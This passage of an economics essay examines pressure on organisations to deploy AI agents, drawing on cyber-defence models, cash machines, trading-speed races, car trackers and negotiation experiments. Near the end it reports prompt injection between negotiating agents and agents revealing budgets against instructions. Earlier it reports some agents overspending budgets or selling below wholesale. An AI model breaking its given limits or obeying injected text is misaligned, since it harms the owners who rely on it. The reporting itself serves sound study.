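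Linking may also change how attackers behave. AI makes it easier to run complicated attacks across several surfaces, but these leave more traces for a defender to connect. Bono argues that above some level of linking, attackers will switch to simpler and weaker attacks. This conclusion is close to an assumption, because the proof starts from the premise that complicated attacks are worthwhile for attackers when nothing is linked and stop being worthwhile when enough is. Attackers who want something very valuable would probably simplify their methods and keep attacking.

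### Too much private defence, too little sharing

In Bono's model with many defenders, an attacker chooses the target with the highest expected value, meaning the chance of success multiplied by what success is worth. One organisation's defence therefore diverts some attacks to other organisations, as in the two-hospital game, and Bono concludes that organisations spend too much on private defence. They also share too few warning signals, because whoever contributes a signal gets only part of the benefit. If a criminal group tries forty councils once each, the pattern may be visible only to someone who can see all forty attempts.

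Bono argues for these two conclusions by analogy with the single-defender results and standard economics, rather than deriving them from a model with many defenders. The description of private defence as zero-sum also looks too strong. Suppose an attacker with AI picks one of two identical organisations. According to the earlier table, the attack succeeds 27.3% of the time if neither has defensive AI and 15.8% if both have the moderate amount. The organisations may have paid too much for this improvement, but they have reduced the overall chance of a successful attack, not just shifted attacks from one to the other.

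Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016) derive overspending on protection in *Network security and contagion*, though not for AI. In their model, each organisation pays for a chance of being immune to an infection that would otherwise spread through it to its neighbours. If attacks land at random, protecting one organisation also helps protect its neighbours, so organisations in identical positions spend too little, and each has less reason to spend when others spend more.

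If the attacker can see who is well protected and choose targets accordingly, protection also diverts attacks to other organisations. One organisation's spending can then make another a likelier target and give it more reason to spend. In one example with two connected organisations, each buys a 66% chance of immunity, when 63% would be best for the pair. If targeting is hard for the attacker, attacks fall almost evenly and organisations spend too little, as they do when attacks are random. If it is easy enough, they can spend too much. Bono's claim is therefore plausible for attackers who compare targets closely, but it doesn't hold for private defence in general.

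Bono also has an interest in the answer. His Microsoft staff profile, *James Bono*, describes him as an economist in the company's Security division whose work includes demand and the market for security products. Bono (2024) reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* that Microsoft's AI assistant made administrators about 35% more accurate and 30% faster. *The Adversarial Discount* closes by stressing the importance of collecting signals at platform scale, and Microsoft sells such security platforms. None of this affects the algebra, which anyone can check. But the model does not include platforms, and a public agency or a group of hospitals could also link signals.

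### Careless neighbours

An organisation's incentive to protect itself can also fall when others are careless. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies protection against risks that depend partly on what others do. Its main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen checked bags. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags but has no time to check bags transferred from the other airline, and either could contain a bomb.

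In their illustration, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb from its own passengers, and any airline has a 10% chance of receiving one from a partner that doesn't screen. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, which is more than it costs. If the other doesn't, screening saves only 180, because there is a 10% chance that a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to. Both outcomes are stable, with an expected loss for each airline of 185 if both screen and 280 if neither does.

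Unprotected neighbours reduce the value of protecting yourself more in a computer network than among airlines, because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities and nine unprotected neighbours, the formulas in Kunreuther and Heal give a value of about 181 for an airline and 77 for a computer. As the network grows, the value for a computer approaches zero. An agent guarding a hospital's own systems may therefore achieve little if the hospital's suppliers are insecure. Bono similarly accepts that linked signals can't prevent the initial break-in when attackers come in through a supplier's compromised software, though they can help to catch what the attackers do next.

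Others' protection can thus push an organisation's own incentive in either direction. Kunreuther and Heal's other examples include burglar alarms and vaccination.

| Example | Your own protection is worth | Why | Effect of others' protection on you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible burglar alarms | More if others have them | Burglars turn to houses without alarms | Harmful |
| Bag screening and computer networks | More if others have it | Less of the danger comes from others, so your own precautions remove more of what is left | Helpful |
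| Vaccination | Less if others have it | The infection is less likely to reach you | Helpful |

A hospital that buys protection soon after its neighbours could be in the same position as either the householder or the airline. Only a rise in attacks on the hospital after its neighbours bought protection would be consistent with their purchases having forced it to buy.

### Cheaper attacks on neglected organisations

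Many organisations have stayed safe without much protection because they weren't worth attacking. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026), attacks on a defended target stop being worthwhile only when the defence's success rate exceeds 1 − (cost of an attack ÷ benefit of a successful attack).

Suppose an attack costs 40, and a successful one is worth 100 against a bank and 30 against a small clinic. To make attacks unprofitable, the bank must stop more than 60% of them. The clinic needs no defence, because even a successful attack on it would lose money. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to 5, the clinic becomes a target even though its own systems have not changed. It must now stop more than 83% of attacks, and the bank more than 95%.

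Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that AI will do this to a large part of the economy. They call the organisations at risk "trailing-edge" because they run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. Neglecting security was often a reasonable risk while skilled attackers were scarce. AI can carry out more of an attack without human help, coach people with little skill and remove clues that help investigators identify attackers. It can also find vulnerable systems faster, which makes targeting easier and so, by Acemoglu and colleagues' reasoning, should increase diversion.

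AI also shortens the time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first working attack. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model far weaker than today's, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the public descriptions and the software's change history. A year after their paper, Microsoft's David Weston told the Black Hat security conference that AI was making advanced attacks cheaper, faster and more common, according to IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026).

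Murphy and Stone cite British government figures from 2025 to show how exposed organisations are. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 47% of businesses had since adopted two-factor login, and that the share among the smallest firms had risen from 35% to 43% in a year. Basic security has improved, but the figures don't establish that AI-equipped attackers caused the improvement. They also fit poorly with the idea that organisations generally spend too much on private defence, since most businesses still lacked a cheap and well-known precaution.

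Two attacks in 2017 exposed the same weaknesses. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. The credit agency Equifax was warned about a serious flaw and updated most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in two months later, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its updates and keep an accurate inventory of its systems. Murphy and Stone think an AI inventory tool might have found the forgotten application, but an ordinary automated register could have done so too.

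The strongest argument for deploying an agent is that it could install updates itself. Murphy and Stone argue that most organisations are held back by applying fixes, and that producing fixes faster would help much less. But an update can break a critical system, so an agent that installs updates needs testing, human approval and a way to undo its changes. An organisation that doesn't know which systems it runs can't set up those safeguards. The organisations most exposed to cheap attacks are therefore likely to be among the least ready for agents, but they can adopt two-factor login and retire old servers without one.

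Basic security may not be enough for long. Murphy and Stone warn that matching today's best defenders won't suffice, because attacks will arrive faster. If attackers need only hours to exploit a newly published flaw, a two-week update policy is too slow, and a small team can't keep up by hand. This is a reason to automate, but not necessarily to deploy an agent. Suppliers' automatic updates can cover standard software, while systems built in-house are harder to automate safely. Weston proposed automated repair and memory-safe code, which prevents a common class of programming errors. Software makers would have to do much of that work, and their customers would benefit once they installed the updated software.

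The risk of deploying agents too early may be greatest just after an attack. Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack, and they expect a wave of attacks to make security staff even harder to hire. A company that has just been attacked and can't hire security staff would have a reason to buy an agent it can't yet supervise. Murphy and Stone offer no evidence that companies have done this.

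## Evidence from trading speed, cash machines and theft protection

Researchers can use older technologies to check whether organisations behave as these models suggest, because they have years of records on them, far more than they have on AI agents. Banks lost customers to rivals that had cash machines, and traders lost money to others with faster connections. In Mexico, some cars became more likely to be stolen after thieves learned that other cars carried trackers.

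### Banks and their rivals' cash machines

Hannan and McDowell (1987) tested whether banks installed cash machines sooner once a rival had one. They used failure-time analysis, which here estimates the chance, in each period, that a bank still without a machine will install one. That chance rose after a rival installed one.

The order in which banks install cash machines helps show whether they are reacting to rivals, because a bank can't react to a machine that its rival hasn't installed yet. But two banks in the same town may both be reacting to local conditions, such as growth. Suppose that in one year 20% of banks whose rival already has a machine install one, compared with 10% of other banks. If the first group are all in fast-growing towns, where 20% would have installed one anyway, rivalry explains none of the difference. Researchers can adjust for growth, but not for local conditions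 that nobody has measured.

Sharma's *Behind the Diffusion Curve* found that banks were more likely to introduce cash machines if they operated in urban, high-wage markets or had fast-growing deposits. They were also more likely to if a larger share of the banks around them already had. The 1987 result is therefore consistent with banks reacting to rivals, but doesn't show that they did.

Hernández-Murillo, Llobet and Fuentes (2006) address the problem more directly in *Strategic Online-Banking Adoption*. They followed American commercial banks from 2003 to 2006, by which time about 80% let customers make transactions online. They measured each bank's exposure to adopting rivals by those rivals' share of deposits in its local markets, weighted by how much of the bank's own deposits each market held. A bank with 60% of its deposits in a town where adopting rivals hold half the market, and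 40% in a town where they hold a tenth, would score 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Banks with higher scores adopted sooner, even after the researchers accounted for size, financial health and local market concentration. The result held when they redrew the markets by county or postcode. They also tested whether local conditions were driving both the bank's adoption and its rivals', and found no sign of it. Some doubt remains, because such tests depend on finding something that affects the rivals without directly affecting the bank. Still, this is better evidence that banks reacted to rivals than the timing of adoption alone would be.

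Hernández-Murillo and colleagues conclude that rivals' adoption encouraged banks to offer online services more than it discouraged them. Banks without these services saw their profits fall, although late adopters also had fewer customers left to win. Rivalry probably affected the timing of adoption more than whether banks adopted at all, since an online transaction cost about one cent, against about a dollar at a branch, and the cost of setting up a website was falling quickly.

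Adoption can also spread without hurting anyone who waits. In *Network Externalities and Technology Adoption*, Gowrisankaran and Stavins study an electronic payment system that is worth more to each bank when other banks use it too. A bank may join late because the system has become more useful. One of their methods uses adoption by small branches of large banks. This helps separate rivalry from local conditions, because a head office is unlikely to choose a payment system to suit the area around one small branch.

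Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found that banks had some success in using cash machines to attract competitors' customers. Local markets became more concentrated when large banks adopted the machines and tended to become less concentrated when small banks did. There is thus some evidence that adoption hurt rivals and that rivals then adopted sooner. This doesn't show that they adopted too soon, because a bank that bought a machine a year earlier than planned may have been able to run it well.

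### The race for trading speed

Trading firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and sites on the roofs of exchanges, all to react slightly faster. They are competing for latency arbitrage, the profit from acting first on news everyone can see. Suppose a share sells for £10.00 and news makes it worth £10.05. The trader offering it at £10.00 tries to cancel the offer before others can buy. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so the trader whose message is processed first wins, however small the lead.

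Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this rule for the race. They estimated that a single opportunity, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund tracking the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. In ordinary markets, competition erodes an easy profit, but Budish's slides, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, describe the prize here as looking like a constant, even as traders had to become faster to win it.

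One opportunity reveals little about the whole market, and standard exchange records don't show who lost a race, because a failed order doesn't change the offers on the exchange. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained London Stock Exchange messages that include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data cover the 350 largest British listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, with every message timed to a millionth of a second. If one trader bought a share and another tried to buy or cancel the same offer too late, the researchers could see both attempts.

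The researchers found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each company in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest. The winner typically led by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, or 44% under the broadest definition they tried.

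The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money within a second. But profits came to roughly £42 for every £1 million traded, which the researchers scale up to about $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from nine weeks of trading on one exchange. Most of the $5 billion is a transfer from slower traders and investors to faster ones. The waste is in what firms spend competing for that money, which is a separate cost.

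Not every firm joined the race. Six firms accounted for over 80% of wins and losses, while firms outside that group supplied 58% of the offers that the winners picked off. Aquilina and colleagues show that a slow firm can survive even though it loses every race over its own offers. It can pass the losses on to its customers by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices. Large losses from other parties' technology therefore don't have to lead an organisation to adopt its own if it can pass the losses on. An insurer receiving many AI-written claims, for example, could raise its premiums and put off deploying an agent.

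### Changing the rules so that speed stops paying

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived during each interval, treat them as simultaneous and match them at a single price that balances supply and demand. A trader with a lead of 10 millionths of a second would gain only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, which would happen about once in 10,000 times.

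Otherwise, the trader offering the share at £10.00 has time to withdraw the offer. If the offer stays, the buyers have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.05. Firms can still trade with algorithms, but they compete on price. An agreement to stop buying faster equipment would need policing, whereas batch auctions remove most of the reason to buy it.

Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating these races through market design would cut the cost of trading by 17%. In trades outside races, investors pay just over £300 per £1 million traded, of which roughly £53 covers losses in races. The researchers calculated the saving from the existing market and didn't test what would happen if an exchange switched. Budish also co-wrote both the proposal and this study. Exchanges may be reluctant to switch because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next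 to their own.

### Trackers that thieves can't see

Traders' speed mostly moves money from one party to another. Protection against theft can also shift losses to others, but it can prevent them too. Two studies of Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car, suggest what determines whether protection shifts losses or prevents them. After a theft, the police activate the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. Lojack doesn't make the owner's car less likely to be stolen, because a thief can't tell that it is there.

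Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied the arrival of Lojack car trackers in American cities. According to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on the research, the data cover 57 cities of more than 250,000 people each from 1981 to 1994. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three trackers installed in a central city prevented one theft a year. Owners received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and most of it went to people whose cars were never stolen. In high-crime areas, one more tracker benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost.

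Trackers could have this effect even though only about 2% of cars had one five years after Lojack entered a city. A workshop that dismantles stolen cars handles many of them, and a single tracker can lead the police to it. In the slides' example, if 3% of cars have trackers, a workshop that takes in 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one with a tracker, and one that takes in 100 has a 95% chance. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that trackers led to the break-up of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles.

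The summary also reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after Lojack arrived. These are simple before-and-after changes, so other causes may explain part of them, especially as crime was changing rapidly in those years. The slides put car theft at 1.8 per 100 residents in cities with Lojack, against 1.2 in all the cities studied, and unusually high rates often fall by themselves. Ayres and Levitt make the good point that rates of other crimes didn't change appreciably. A general fall in crime would probably have reduced those too.

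### Trackers that thieves know about

In Mexico, Ford had exclusive use of Lojack for several years. It installed trackers free in certain new models in four states, starting with one state in 2001, and its dealers advertised which models had them. The devices were still hidden, but a thief could identify a protected car by its model and the state it was in.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) matches insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 with car sales by state, model and year. Thieves might have moved between protected and unprotected states, which would have made comparing the two misleading, so the study compares each group of cars with its own earlier record and allows for separate trends in each state. The figures below cover only thefts of insured cars.

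| Group of cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with trackers, in the four states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| The same Ford models in other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%. Thefts of the same models rose by 52% in states without the programme, and by 156% in the nearest of those states. Thieves seem to have gone elsewhere for these models because they were supplying a market for their parts. The 22 extra thefts in other states equal 18% of the 119 prevented, so this visible protection prevented much more theft than it displaced. In the invented two-hospital example, deploying became a trap only when an agent shifted more than 40% of the loss it prevented to the other hospital.

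The evidence that some thefts moved is stronger than the evidence on how many. The 18% figure is uncertain partly because the estimate for other models in the four states is consistent with anything from about 760 fewer thefts a year to 165 more. A rise of 165 would cancel out the whole benefit, though there is no sign of one in the data. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an earlier draft that used slightly different data and methods, concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented.

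The Mexican programme also provided a small test of hidden protection, because thieves couldn't tell which owners still had the recovery service. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep it, and only 60% did. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and still 44% lower in the second, so owners who let the service lapse probably kept much of the benefit.

American buyers paid for protection that mostly helped strangers, so too few people bought it. More drivers got it in Mexico because Ford put it in their cars, but some thefts shifted to other states. Protection is more likely to help neighbours if criminals can't tell who has it and run a serious risk when they guess wrong, and more likely to harm them if criminals can see who has it and have similar targets nearby.

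Diverted thefts could push drivers without trackers to buy them. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that introducing trackers in one area raises demand for them in neighbouring areas, but bases this on the rise in thefts, not on sales data.

### Whether adopters under pressure did worse

These studies do not establish whether organisations that adopted under pressure later had worse results. A fair test would compare organisations that adopted at about the same time, some just after a rival did and some when no rival had, and count the failures in each group. Hospital record systems and enterprise software would suit this test because outages and abandoned projects leave records. Without such a test, the claim that pressure leads to bad deployments rests mainly on theory.

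Research on new products offers a distant comparison. Hoppe cites work by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, where almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average. Earlier studies had left out pioneers that failed, which made going first look safer than it was. But Lilien and Yoon studied 112 new industrial products in France and found that followers did better the earlier they entered. Both studies concern companies selling something new, which have to find customers as well as make the product work, so their problem differs from that of a hospital buying an agent.

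Evidence on adopters themselves is more favourable to going early. Hernández-Murillo and colleagues cite a study of American banks in the late 1990s, in which DeYoung and others found that adopting online banking improved a bank's later performance. The finding covers adopters in general, so banks that felt rushed could have done poorly, but it is a reason not to assume that early adoption is a mistake.

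### What carries over to AI agents

Like the models of pre-emption, the banking results apply best to firms whose rivals use agents to win customers, and poorly to public offices.

Agents can do damage that the older technologies couldn't. A Lojack transmitter sends no signal until the owner reports a theft, and police officers then decide how to respond. If the transmitter fails, the owner is usually no worse off than a driver without one. An agent that handles refunds or disconnects computers can make mistakes whenever it is running. Evidence that trackers were worth far more than they cost therefore can't show that a hospital should deploy a security agent before it is ready.

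Unlike a car tracker, an agent can also give attackers a way in. If attackers learn which organisations run a vulnerable agent, visible adoption could attract attacks, whereas in Mexico it diverted thefts from Ford's customers to others.

Hidden defences may deter online attackers less than hidden Lojack trackers deterred car thieves. A thief who stole a car with a tracker risked prison, as did the workshop that bought it. Someone attacking from another country may lose only a few minutes when a defence works, and can then try the next organisation. To protect other organisations as Lojack protected other car owners, a defensive agent would have to make failed attacks have worse consequences for the attacker, for instance by producing evidence that helps the police shut down a criminal group.

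Agents also improve within months, so a buyer who waits half a year may get a much better product. That makes waiting more valuable than it was for a bank considering a cash machine. But attackers' tools improve too, so a defence that works this year may not last. The Mexican trackers still deterred thieves in their second year, but this is weak evidence that defensive software would last as long, because attackers can test software repeatedly until they find a weakness.

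Batch auctions work because an exchange can set the rules for processing orders. Nobody can control when criminals attack, but public offices often set their own rules. If a council awards grants in order of application, residents whose agents apply within seconds will get the money, and others will want agents too. A closing date, with a lottery among equally deserving applicants, would remove the advantage of speed. It wouldn't reduce the number of applications, so the council would still need a way to read them.

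## Experiments with AI agents and with people in simulated races

The records of cash machines and car thefts leave doubt about causes, because nobody chose at random which banks would face a rival with a machine. Experiments can remove that doubt, but in most recent experiments on AI agents, researchers vary the quality of each party's agent. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) separates unequal access to agents from differences in their quality and number. An organisation that waits has no agent at all, so the pressure argument depends on access, and specifically on how much a party without an agent loses to a party with one.

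### Strong agents against weak ones

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models haggle over real products. Each of nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The 50 products came from a set of electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The seller was given an estimated wholesale price, and the buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. Each pair had 30 rounds to agree.

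To measure the disadvantage of using a weaker model, the researchers first had DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargain with a copy of itself. They then replaced one side with a weaker model.

| Weaker model | Extra paid when it was the buyer | Fall in price when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last column as lost earnings, but the figures are changes in the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit would be much larger. If a product costs the seller 80 and normally sells for 100, a 14% lower price removes 70% of the profit. The averages cover only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and they mostly reflect the homes, since the average deal was about $1.4 million.

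Some agents also broke the limits they had been given. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget about 12% of the time as a buyer and sold below the wholesale price about 8% of the time, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Other agents kept haggling until the rounds ran out, even after the seller named a final price. Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their average discount was up to 9 percentage points smaller.

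All nine models are now old, but gaps between models persist. Liu, Gu and Song (2026) found substantial gaps across more than 110 negotiation tasks in *AgenticPay*. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) also found a gap when agents traded real goods for real owners. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its model, Claude, what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without human approval.

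Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price in the market was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, to the same buyer. The price estimates are less certain than the difference in the number of deals, because the agents chose whom to trade with and Opus may have found better opportunities.

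People with the weaker model hardly noticed their losses. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. This weakens the link between losses and deployment, because a manager who hasn't noticed a loss has no reason to buy an agent to prevent it unless an auditor or a vendor points it out.

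Everyone in both experiments had an agent, so neither measures what an organisation loses by waiting. If an experienced human buyer would have done as well as DeepSeek-R1, a firm in Zhu and colleagues' market would have lost nothing by waiting and about 2% by deploying GPT-3.5. The losses from using weak agents may therefore be a reason to wait for a better one. These losses put more pressure on organisations that have already deployed, which may have to keep upgrading.

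### Haggling with and without agents

*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, comes closer to the right comparison because it covers the same negotiation with and without agents. Each participant wrote instructions for one agent that would buy a used Toyota and another that would sell it. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned more if their agents did well. Other participants bargained with each other directly on the same terms. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a marketing page from eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, describes what appears to be this study and gives the group sizes as 299 and 304.

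According to eLLMo, people split the money evenly in about 35% of deals and agents did so in about 14%, and outcomes varied 16.5% more with agents. *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a summary of a talk by Imas, reports that differences between the people who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation in the agents' results. Changing the model made little difference.

Anthropic found nearly the opposite, that the model mattered but telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or sales. Both results could be right. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote and tested a whole strategy, whereas Anthropic's were interviewed for less than ten minutes, and Anthropic tested only one feature of their requests. If instructions matter as much as Imas and colleagues found, buying the same model as a rival won't be enough to keep up, and an organisation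 in a hurry could get little benefit from a good model because its instructions are poor.

In terms of the invented example of two hospitals, Imas and colleagues' experiment covers the cases where both wait and where both deploy. The pressure to deploy comes from the mixed case, where only one deploys, but their slides leave bargaining between agents and humans to the "next phase". Suppose human sellers get $2,000 of the $4,000 when they face people but only $1,500 when they face agents. Outside agents then cost each seller $500. If a seller's own agent would get $1,900 against the same buyers, deploying it recovers $400. If the agent would also get only $1,500, the seller still loses $500 but gains nothing by deploying. To tell these situations apart, a researcher needs to test both a human seller against an agent and an agent seller against a human.

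Other bargaining experiments leave the same gap. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) finds that 216 people and several language models achieved similar total gains when each group traded only among themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports on 243 people who played three bargaining games, one with an AI adviser, one with an AI coach and one with a delegate that could act for them. They preferred the adviser, but groups gained most when the delegate was available. In games like these, better bargaining can increase the total to be shared, so one party's agent needn't harm the others. But all three games offered some AI help, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without any.

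### An agent trained without rivals

An agent that does well in tests can still do badly in the market. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in a simulated freight market, where carriers compete to move shippers' goods. Nine negotiating programs, from fixed rules to machine learning, played both roles. After the negotiations, a matching procedure paired shippers with carriers, and shippers ranked the carriers by price, so a carrier could agree a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

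One program had learned by trial and reward to get good prices from one counterpart at a time, with no rivals present. As a carrier, it won a match in 62% of negotiations when nine carriers faced nine shippers, but in only 16% when the researchers cut the number of shippers to seven. At least two carriers have to go unmatched in the smaller market, but seven of the other eight programs still won a match in 62% or more of negotiations.

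The program's earnings fell less sharply than its win rate. When it did win a match in the smaller market, it earned roughly $250 above the route's reference price. Averaged over all negotiations, it made about $41, which was 55% less than in the larger market. A second version, which the researchers had trained against rivals, won 92% of the time but made slightly less, at $36.

The second version was also flawed. It hadn't learned to respond to the input that tracked how its other negotiations were going, because that input had never varied in training. As a shipper, it earned less than all eight other programs in two of the three market conditions. Simple rule-based programs also kept winning matches without training against rivals. The researchers therefore don't claim that this training explains why the second version avoided the collapse.

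They also entered nine language models in a smaller version of the market. The models lost clearly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. All nine were openly available models that could run on a single computer. They were far weaker than today's best models, so their losses are a poor guide to how current agents would do.

The tournament can't measure what organisations lose by waiting either, because nobody in it negotiated by hand. It is more useful as evidence about testing, since an agent that passed every one-to-one trial could still fail once competitors' agents were bidding for the same customers. A haulage firm that monitored its matches could notice a drop and switch the agent off, but without monitoring it might lose jobs for months before anyone knew why.

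### Falling behind in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people take risks in a race. They recruited players online and analysed 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each player played a company racing a rival to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

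In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, but this did not affect the other player. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

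Under these rules, a player's best choice depends on what the rival does. The table shows a player's expected points in a race of average length (nine rounds) if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
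| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. When it is 60% or 90%, a player limited to these two plans does best by matching the rival. The choices are then strategic complements, as in the version of the hospital example where neither hospital wants to deploy first but each would follow the other.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% of the time in each of the other two. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted fewer Unsafe choices at 90% than at 60% (they added the 10% group later). They had also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The paper's central findings, on position and on the rival's choices, come from exploratory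 analyses run after these null results, so they need to be tested on new data.

A rival's behaviour was the strongest predictor in the main analysis. For a player who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But two players who both like to gamble would also produce this pattern. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the multiplier fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

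The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a quarter. That effect just reached significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, in the same estimates, players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead.

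The rules also give a losing player a reason to gamble. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so Unsafe choices carry no risk for a player who fails to catch up. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who chooses Safe once, then Unsafe for the other eight rounds, loses narrowly and keeps 16.6 points. A player who also always chooses Unsafe ties and can expect only 6.8. By contrast, a hospital whose agent corrupts patient records suffers even if it is behind other hospitals. Its patients suffer too, whereas a setback in the game hurts only the player who has it.

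Every player also had a rival, and Unsafe choices paid more in each round regardless, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. A group playing for the same payments against a fixed target, with no rival, would have provided the comparison.

### New ways to lose

Besides giving attackers another way in, an agent can weaken its owner's position in a negotiation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some sellers asked the buyer's agent for its budget early in the conversation. Many agents revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and some then paid more than the listed price. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations with each other. One tactic that emerged was prompt injection, which means feeding another party's agent text that it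 treats as a command.

Anthropic warns that trade between agents could bring more such attacks. Its own market is a poor test of this danger because the participants were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another. These experiments also don't measure how much using an agent adds to an organisation's exposure, since human buyers reveal their budgets too. Measuring that would require trying the same trick on the same organisation with and without an agent.

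### The missing experiment

Laboratory experiments can show that a mechanism exists, such as a weaker agent getting a worse price, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often organisations behave that way. Each player in the simulated race decided alone, within two minutes, with a few pounds at stake. A hospital has lawyers, a procurement team and a budget set months earlier, all of which could slow its reaction to outside agents, though its board may also panic after an attack. None of these experiments asked managers to decide whether their organisation should deploy an agent.

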